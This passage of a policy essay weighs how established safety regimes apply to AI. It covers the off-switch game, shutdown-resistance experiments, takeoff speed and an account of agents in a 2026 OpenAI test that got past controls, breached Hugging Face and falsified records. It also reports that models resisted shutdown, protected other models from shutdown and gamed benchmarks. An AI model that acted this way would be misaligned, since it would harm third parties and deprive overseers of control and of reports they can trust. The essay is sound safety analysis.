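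Even when a disaster reveals a safety problem, regulators don't always act in time to prevent another. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the control system. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash happened less than five months after the first.

Accidents can create political pressure for regulation as well as provide technical lessons. An essay in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, which Minval published in Russian, argues that AI has had no decisive moment like the use of nuclear weapons in 1945, when fear turned into political action. It says that the year's incidents alarmed Washington but are unlikely to sustain the pressure needed for lasting oversight, because they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale harm. It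 adds that waiting for a worse incident would be too dangerous. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("luck can run out"), a Romanian summary, says that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Victor agrees that probably no AI incident so far is enough to make companies regulate themselves seriously.

The evidence on this is mixed. The incidents helped produce a bill in Congress, the California recommendations and several pauses in training, even though they killed nobody. But most of these measures are still voluntary or unfinished, and public attention may move on. Rules also came slowly after Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened 12 years later, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect only in 1970. If AI progresses much faster than nuclear weapons did, a 25-year delay after a disaster would be far too long.

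### Whether organisations can prevent every accident

Three Mile Island also started an argument about whether better management can prevent such accidents at all. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that it can't in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, small faults combine in ways that nobody expected and that operators can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in. A system with both properties will occasionally have a serious accident however careful its staff are. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is one more part that can fail or mislead people, as the light for the stuck valve did. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons,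 and tolerating aviation while continuing to improve it.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts disagreed. They studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, had people check each other's work and studied small errors closely. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. INPO shares their belief that good habits can make a hazardous machine safe.

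Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected the optimists to do better, since the weapons had never gone off by accident, but he found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Someone had wired the alarm wrongly at a base in Wisconsin, so it signalled pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

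Perrow's theory also has a weakness, because complexity and coupling are hard to measure, so almost any accident can look normal afterwards. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island doesn't fit the theory, because managers had a clear warning from Davis-Besse and didn't pass it on. That was an ordinary failure, which a better organisation could have avoided.

AI agents have both of Perrow's properties to a worrying degree. They act much faster than people can follow, and hundreds working together can produce results that no one planned. Developers can loosen the coupling by limiting how many agents run together and requiring approval for irreversible steps. They will find it harder to imitate an aircraft carrier's crew, which becomes reliable by repeating the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly. AI developers replace their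 main models every few months, and their staff have to learn how each new one behaves while customers are already using it.

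## What kind of hazard AI is, and whether it resists its safeguards

Fires, reactors, aircraft and warheads can be very dangerous, but they don't work against the people trying to make them safe. An AI system that pursues a goal might, because being stopped would keep it from reaching that goal. It might disable its off switch, as the cognitive scientist Ben Bergen suggested, or persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it.

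Here, a system has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result and switches to another action when one fails. This doesn't require anything like a human desire.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry back to a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined people controlling intelligent machines by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a machine wouldn't need a survival instinct to resist being turned off, because it can't finish its task once it is off. As Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Staying on helps with almost any task, and so do money and access to computers. This pattern is called instrumental convergence.

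Some existing safety rules already have to deal with people who try to defeat them. An arsonist can close the valve that feeds the sprinklers, and permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, exist because a thief might try to arm a stolen weapon. Engineers call protection against accidents "safety" and protection against opponents "security". If AI agents resist their safeguards, lawmakers should borrow more from the security rules for launch centres and bank vaults than from the safety rules for fire extinguishers.

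Failure rates also mean less against an opponent. Suppose that a barrier stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts to get past it, and that 20,000 agents each try once, independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent. A fire that gets past a sprinkler doesn't make the next fire any better at it, but if an agent that gets past the barrier can tell the others how, the barrier may soon stop none of them.

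### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues asked when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

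Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The human knows which it is and the robot doesn't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action only if it is good.

The robot therefore does best by keeping the switch working. If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

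Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether by stopping a good action or allowing a bad one, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is still better than switching off when e is below about 0.43, so an uncertain robot will accept a rather poor supervisor.

A more confident robot gains by deferring only if the person supervising it makes fewer mistakes. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot gains by deferring only if the person's error rate, e, is below about 0.095. At 0.99 and 0.01, the limit falls to about 0.02. A person who is wrong one time in ten is therefore a good enough supervisor for the first robot but not for the other two.

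Sometimes the confident robot is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a bad idea. But an off switch is meant for robots that are wrongly confident, and they reach the same answer by the same calculation.

The game's assumptions are generous. The robot aims only at the human's good, a condition developers don't know how to guarantee. The human understands the action well enough to judge it. The two play only once, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, learning more from that source and then deciding for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original game's assumptions about the shape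 of the robot's uncertainty and the pattern of human error as typically unrealistic. It drops them and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The game also leaves out persuasion. If a robot could talk the human into approving anything, deferring would be worth the same as acting at once (−2 in the first example), and the switch would protect nobody. Only a robot with some aim other than the human's good would have a reason to persuade the human this way.

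Developers can't solve the problem just by making systems less sure of themselves. A robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is ineffective, and it becomes less effective as it has more actions to choose from. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried a different approach, training simple game-playing agents to have no preference between a short run and a long one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a possible drawback, using an example in which an agent can press a button that extends a game from two steps to five, letting it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, but an agent with no preference about the game's length chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long one offers.

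### What happened at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got past real safeguards, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must exploit a particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the protections it includes in the versions customers use.

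METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

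OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give the main dates:

- June 27: A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- July 4 to 7: The agents' activity knocked out a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests.
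- July 8: Agents got past the new controls.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- July 19 to 21: A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and stop the tests. On July 20 it connected its agents to the intrusion, and the next day it said so publicly.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. This is a familiar kind of failure, much like the one before Three Mile Island. The events of July 8 are less familiar because the AI studied a repair and looked for another way out, which steam can't do when engineers fix a faulty valve.

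OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions. But METR found that many agents could already produce the right flag without solving the exercise. These agents expected the automated scorer to check how they had got the flag, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

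Impossible exercises caused much of the trouble. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but many joined it anyway because they expected the results to help the group. METR also found that about 7 percent of the agent records it examined contained falsified entries, all small in scale, and that the agents said they meant to fool the scorer rather than people.

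Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). This is probably true, but it isn't very reassuring, because a fire also does damage without any intent. The agents worked against the safeguards because the safeguards were keeping them from a high score.

The investigation had limits. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could redact what they wrote. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI tools to read it, and they say those tools were often unreliable. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during these exercises can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company's own figure suggests that the agents' behaviour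 depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

The Hugging Face agents worked against barriers and a scorer. Other researchers have tested directly whether models resist being switched off. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

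Nobody had told these models that shutting down mattered more than finishing the maths. When the researchers told them to comply, the resistance rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2 percent. A team at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models it tested. Most of the original result therefore looks like confusion about which instruction took priority.

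Evidence conflicts on whether models resist shutdown in order to survive. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more when they learned they would never run again. But when the DeepMind team told models that they would be wiped and then replaced by a more capable system, the models shut down without resisting. DeepMind's version of the test gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which may explain the difference.

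A newer set of tests is meant to more closely resemble ordinary work. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven computing tasks, such as saving the results of a long training run before a scheduled shutdown. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions of the task. The shortcuts included tampering with shutdown controls and spending another team's budget.

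The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of those runs, and the other eight models took it in only about 2 percent of theirs. Telling a model that success was critical had little effect on the rate, but blocking the official route raised it by 15.7 percentage points.

That last result fits the Hugging Face incident, which also began with exercises that agents couldn't complete honestly. It suggests an easy precaution. Developers could let agents report that a task is impossible, and reward them when they are right. This wouldn't replace barriers, but it would give agents less reason to look for a way past them.

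Agents may also protect each other. Fortune (2026) reports on a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which all seven models tested disobeyed instructions in order to prevent another model from being shut down. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a developer that uses one model to monitor another can't assume that the monitor will report what it detects.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic review of this research in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and would hold outside the laboratory. They rate the evidence for self-preservation, persuasion and strategic deception as "weakly plausible",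 which means that some evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that the danger is unlikely. The evidence on whether models can copy themselves and keep running independently is mixed. No study scored high on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the Hugging Face incident. The incident supplies some of what they found missing, because the agents attacked a company's working systems rather than simulated ones. But it was a single incident under unusual conditions, and it is better evidence of whether agents will get round barriers than of whether they will resist a direct order to stop.

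### The case that resistance is a side issue

Many people think this attention to resistance is misplaced. They doubt that AI systems have any drive to survive, and they point out that most of the harm AI does involves no resistance.

The Hugging Face agents offer some evidence that AI agents do not always put their own survival first. According to METR, some of them volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the results, and several crashed.

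Thorstad adds that instrumental convergence proves less than its supporters think. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals, but it could have others, including respect for people's wishes. To conclude that agents would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe, one has to assume that they care very little about the catastrophe or about the people asking them to stop. He thinks the experiments don't show that agents would resist such a shutdown either. Palisade tested only one type of task, maths problems that put nobody in danger, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models.

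Thorstad thinks mathematical arguments have the same gap. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by staying on will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows from interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that an urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on may do harm, and that an agent with any respect for people's wishes will give that weight. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

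Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar reach a result similar to Thornley's by assuming that training leaves an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations completely open. Thorstad finds this implausible, because models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

These are good objections to the claim that resistance is inevitable. But they rely on training to produce agents that care enough about what people want, and the Hugging Face agents are a worrying example of how that can fail. They could tell that the attack was out of bounds but carried it out anyway for the sake of a score. An agent can be dangerous in this way without a drive to survive if its goal affects its behaviour more than the rule against the action does.

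The argument about everyday harm is harder to answer. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan, much simpler than a modern AI model, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. The state had no difficulty switching it off, but each accusation looked like a routine decision, so nobody with the power to stop the system did so for almost two years. Stopping it didn't return the money the state had already taken.

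Correcting a chatbot's bad advice would also do far more good than shutting the chatbot down. Suppose that it has 50 million conversations a day and one in a million leads to an injury. Fifty people are hurt every day, but a shutdown would end all the other conversations too, including some that prevent injuries. The tools for correcting the advice are testing, complaints procedures and liability.

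When people misuse AI, the model is usually following instructions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful causes, such as radicalisation, when a user asked. Recent GPT and Claude models hardly ever did, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Cutting off an abusive customer therefore helps only until that person moves to a more compliant model, and withdrawing the compliant model takes it away from everyone who uses it properly.

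In discussing nuclear surety, War on the Rocks argues that armed forces keep warheads in their own custody, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely and quickly as they can. A safeguard designed for a few closely held objects is poorly suited to a product that millions of people use for their own purposes.

All this is a strong argument against making the off switch the centre of AI law, but a much weaker one against having an off switch at all. Falls kill roughly ten times as many Americans as fires do, yet building codes sensibly require sprinklers as well as handrails. An AI law can likewise contain one set of rules for biased decisions and another for agents that break into other people's computers, as long as legislators don't expect either set to address both problems.

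### What evidence would decide between the two views

Better tests could settle part of the disagreement. If resistance disappears when the instructions are clear and the task is possible, and does not return as models become more capable, Thorstad is right to treat it as a fault that developers can fix. If more capable models resist more often under those same conditions, AI is a hazard that works against its safeguards. *Instrumental Choices* suits this purpose because anyone can run its tasks on each new generation of models.

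But small tests can't rule out rare behaviour. Each model in *Instrumental Choices* completed 168 runs. By the same arithmetic as for safety certificates, a model that took no shortcuts in 168 runs might still take them about 1.8 percent of the time, which would mean tens of thousands of shortcuts over millions of tasks.

What causes the behaviour in training matters at least as much as how often it occurs. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and probing of its computer systems both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedy addresses the cause. If retraining removed the behaviour even on unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it comes naturally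 to any capable agent. The idea would gain support if the behaviour returned whenever the agents faced a new kind of obstacle.

Nobody yet knows whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. METR's investigation didn't cover this, and no responsible laboratory would test it by giving them a real chance to do harm. Uuk and colleagues accept that, for this reason, the evidence on the most dangerous behaviour may never become very strong. Lawmakers who insist on proof before they act may therefore be asking for an experiment that should not take place.

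Accidents will provide some of the missing evidence if outsiders can examine them. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. METR saw the records because OpenAI invited its team in. A developer with more to hide could have refused, so a legal right of access after serious incidents would be more useful than another round of maths problems.

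## Whether there is time to act

An agent that looks for a way round its barriers is much less dangerous if people have months to notice and respond. How long they have depends partly on how fast AI improves, so arguments about time usually become arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction between fast and slow takeoff its usual form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. Many later writers use only two categories. In this report, a fast takeoff takes days or months and a slow one takes years.

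People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up the development of better AI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a note published by METR (2026), two of its researchers explain that some people apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for research that needs no humans. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) includes cases in which people still do almost all the work. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the strength of the feedback is what matters for safeguards.

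### The objection

The argument against relying on familiar safety rules goes like this:

1. A safeguard that people operate works only if they can detect the danger, decide what to do and act before the harm is beyond recall.
2. In a fast takeoff, the harm would be beyond recall before they had finished.
3. So safeguards that people operate would fail in a fast takeoff.

The second premise compares two lengths of time, and both vary widely between hazards, as the five examples in the table show. The last row uses a forecast from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The paper calculates that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, if research keeps producing progress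 as it has and nothing else slows it down.

| Case | Time available | Time taken | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room fire | 150 seconds until a "fast" fire gives off about a megawatt | 38 seconds to fetch an extinguisher from 75 feet away at a walk | Fire engineers' growth formula; OSHA's distance limit |
| Nuclear launch decision | About 30 minutes until missiles arrive from Russia | Less than 10 minutes for the president to decide, then about 3 to send the order and launch from land | Congressional Research Service; Knight-Boyle |
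| Knight Capital | About 1 second until the unwanted shares passed the account's $2 million limit | About 45 minutes | SEC |
| Hugging Face incident | 14 days from the first alert to the break-in | 22 to 24 days from the first alert until OpenAI stopped the tests | OpenAI |
| Passage of a law | About 18 months until AI progress is ten times as fast, counted from full automation | 39 months from the proposal of the EU's AI Act to its entry into force | Chan and colleagues; European Commission |

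People can respond to the fire and the missiles in time because others prepared most of the response beforehand. Someone hung the extinguisher within reach, and officers wrote the strike plans long before the president had to choose one. Knight's staff, by contrast, had to work out a response while the losses grew.

The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit the objection very well. OpenAI had two weeks between the first alert and the break-in, which was plenty of time to stop a test, but its staff saw no need to. With a slower AI system they would have had more time and might still have made the same decision.

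### What a delay costs

If a quantity doubles every d days, a delay of r days multiplies it by

2^(r/d)

Suppose a regulator takes 90 days to respond to a warning. If the quantity being monitored doubles every 120 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(90/120), or about 1.7, in that time. If it doubles every 7 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(90/7), or about 7,400. The regulator could tolerate the first increase, but the second would leave it with a very different problem from the original one.

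Lawmaking takes too long to keep up, even at the slower rate. The AI Act took 39 months, or about 1,200 days. A quantity that doubles every 120 days would double ten times in that period, growing by a factor of about 1,000.

The 120 days come from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete. Doubling that length does not mean doubling the harm. According to Chan and colleagues, in 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take experts seconds, and they can now do ones that take hours to days. That is an increase of a thousandfold or more, but AI has not become a thousand times as harmful. Harm can also jump when ability grows only a little. An agent that can do only nine of the ten steps needed to rob a bank through its computers steals nothing, but a small improvement may let it steal all the money.

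The formula also helps show what a takeoff of days would require. Ord points to the "generation time", the time it takes to get from one AI system to a better successor. He shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Major training runs can now take three months or more. With 90-day generations, a quantity that doubled every week would have to grow 7,400-fold from each model to the next, which is hard to believe.

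A takeoff that fast would therefore need much shorter generations. Developers can shorten them by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computing power. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either method can shorten them.

### How fast AI is improving

METR times people on a large set of tasks, then tests which of those tasks AI models can do. Its original chart showed that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The method has become less reliable as models have improved. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, because the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had tested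 with the same software. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR's update that month included longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Models did much worse on the judgement tasks. When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. This matters for takeoff because somebody has to decide which research is worth doing, and there is no automatic way to check that decision.

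Evidence from inside the companies shows the feedback more directly. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of its report, where it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

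METR then published its own estimate after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. It concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

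Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on METR's choices. It falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow. Still, the result supersedes Anthropic's public statement from August, partly because METR included models that the company hadn't released. An estimate without the newest of those models was about 1.7. A regulator that looked only at released models would therefore learn of an acceleration late.

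OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its agents now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's data. They succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Staff still credit people with most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by Epoch AI, the research group that created the index.

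The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known forecasts of a takeoff are badly wrong. He says benchmarks favour neat tasks that a machine can mark, while real work is messy. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that agents at OpenAI complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

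Naam is right that benchmarks make today's agents look more useful than they are, since OpenAI's agents fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person a morning. His argument that progress is slow is weaker. The success rate on those tasks doubled within a year, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they hand over harder work as the agents improve, the figures understate the improvement. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published enough, although the evidence of acceleration is strongest there.

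Even METR's central estimate is far from a takeoff within days. If doubling the pace cuts a 120-day doubling time to 60 days, growth during the regulator's 90-day delay rises from a factor of about 1.7 to about 2.8. That makes a slow response more harmful, but people still have time to act.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

The pace of AI progress could change quickly if better AI produced enough research to keep progress accelerating without companies hiring more researchers or buying more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-sustaining acceleration.

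Their rough calculation uses points on the Epoch index. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing a developer needs to reach a given ability, has tripled each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. A tripling of efficiency adds about 7.1 points to the index. To keep up the pace without more people or chips, those 7.1 points would have to triple research productivity by themselves. Each point would then have to add

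ln 3 / 7.1 ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percent, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each point adds more than that, progress accelerates.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. AI made engineers little or no faster at the start of that period. Anthropic's engineers later reported that it made them four times as productive, which gives

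ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent a point. The true figure is probably lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineers don't speed up every part of research. But the authors also think the gain per point is rising.

By October, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that model scored, say, 22 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain would be about 11 percent per point, closer to the threshold but still below it. METR regards the informal polls behind the 12-times figure as very weak evidence.

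Chan and colleagues also think that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Their forecast of progress ten times faster than today's depends on a quantity called r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software means more AI researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. Past data from three areas of AI research suggest values between 1.2 and 1.9.

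These estimates come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew quickly. A company with millions of AI systems doing research might run short of chips for their experiments. The limited evidence suggests that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, though it might if small experiments reliably show what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether small experiments are enough as mixed, and much of the disagreement about a fast takeoff is over this question.

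### Safeguards that need no human decision

The objection applies to safeguards that people operate. A sprinkler works without anyone turning it on, and financial markets have automatic safeguards that act much faster than a person could. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, and close for the day if it falls 20 percent. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an automatic mechanism in Chicago paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, according to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

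China had a much worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. The breaker closed the markets twice in its first four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the regulator suspended it that week. AI agents might also react to a threshold they know about, for example by keeping their activity just below the level that triggers a halt.

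An automatic halt would still have been useful in the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI's system had stopped the test at the first alert and kept it stopped until someone had fully explained what happened, the agents would have lost their chance two weeks before the break-in.

An automatic safeguard against takeoff itself is harder to design. Agents that rapidly improve an AI model may not trigger any alarm, because they are doing exactly what the company wants. Some researchers therefore suggest using the pace of progress as the trigger. Ord's possible rules include monthly limits on capability growth and compulsory pauses at certain levels. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, calls for a "speed limit" and a way to shut down high-stakes experiments.

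A law could limit each developer to gaining 2 points a month on the Epoch index, or 24 a year. Epoch estimates progress at 14 points a year, so the limit would constrain a developer only once its models were improving about 1.7 times that fast. Until then, testing would be almost the only burden. But a regulator can't score a model before it exists, so developers would have to test models at intervals during training and stop if one improved too much. They would also need tests that models hadn't already mastered and couldn't easily cheat on, which METR is finding harder to make.

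### Rules adopted before they are needed

Laws take years to pass, but the safeguards they require can work very quickly once in place. A rule requiring sprinklers may have taken a decade to write, but a sprinkler opens within minutes of a fire starting. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in the same way, by adopting measures now so that they can activate them as evidence of an acceleration appears.

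This is a good reply to anyone who thinks regulation is pointless because AI moves too fast. It works less well for dangers that nobody has identified, since legislators can't specify a safeguard against them. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use a badly designed rule to slow every company except a favoured one. A speed limit in one country also doesn't slow developers in another, so governments would need ways to verify each other's compliance, which take time to build.

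Some responses will stay slow however well people prepare. In computer security, AI can help defenders find and repair weaknesses about as quickly as it helps attackers exploit them. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while the vaccine has to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. Safeguards against biological weapons therefore have to work mainly before anyone releases a virus, even if takeoff is slow.

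### Which measurements would settle the matter

The response time is the easier of the two to measure. Developers could measure it with the same unannounced drills that would prepare their staff for an alarm. If staff needed three weeks, as in the Hugging Face case, even a slow takeoff would be a problem.

Regulators can't judge the pace of AI from a simple chart of progress alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that progress can be rapid without feeding itself, and that it can start to feed itself before any acceleration is visible. Companies that share improvements can also reach that point together when none of them would alone, so regulators need figures from the whole industry.

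Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to report the growth in algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The most useful experiment would give randomly chosen research teams a newer model and compare their progress with other teams' progress. If the gain per index point rose well above 15 percent, a fast takeoff would become much more plausible. Companies could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If extra staff achieved little without extra computing power, chips would be a bottleneck and a slow takeoff would be more likely. Developers should also report their generation times, which they can calculate from their own records.

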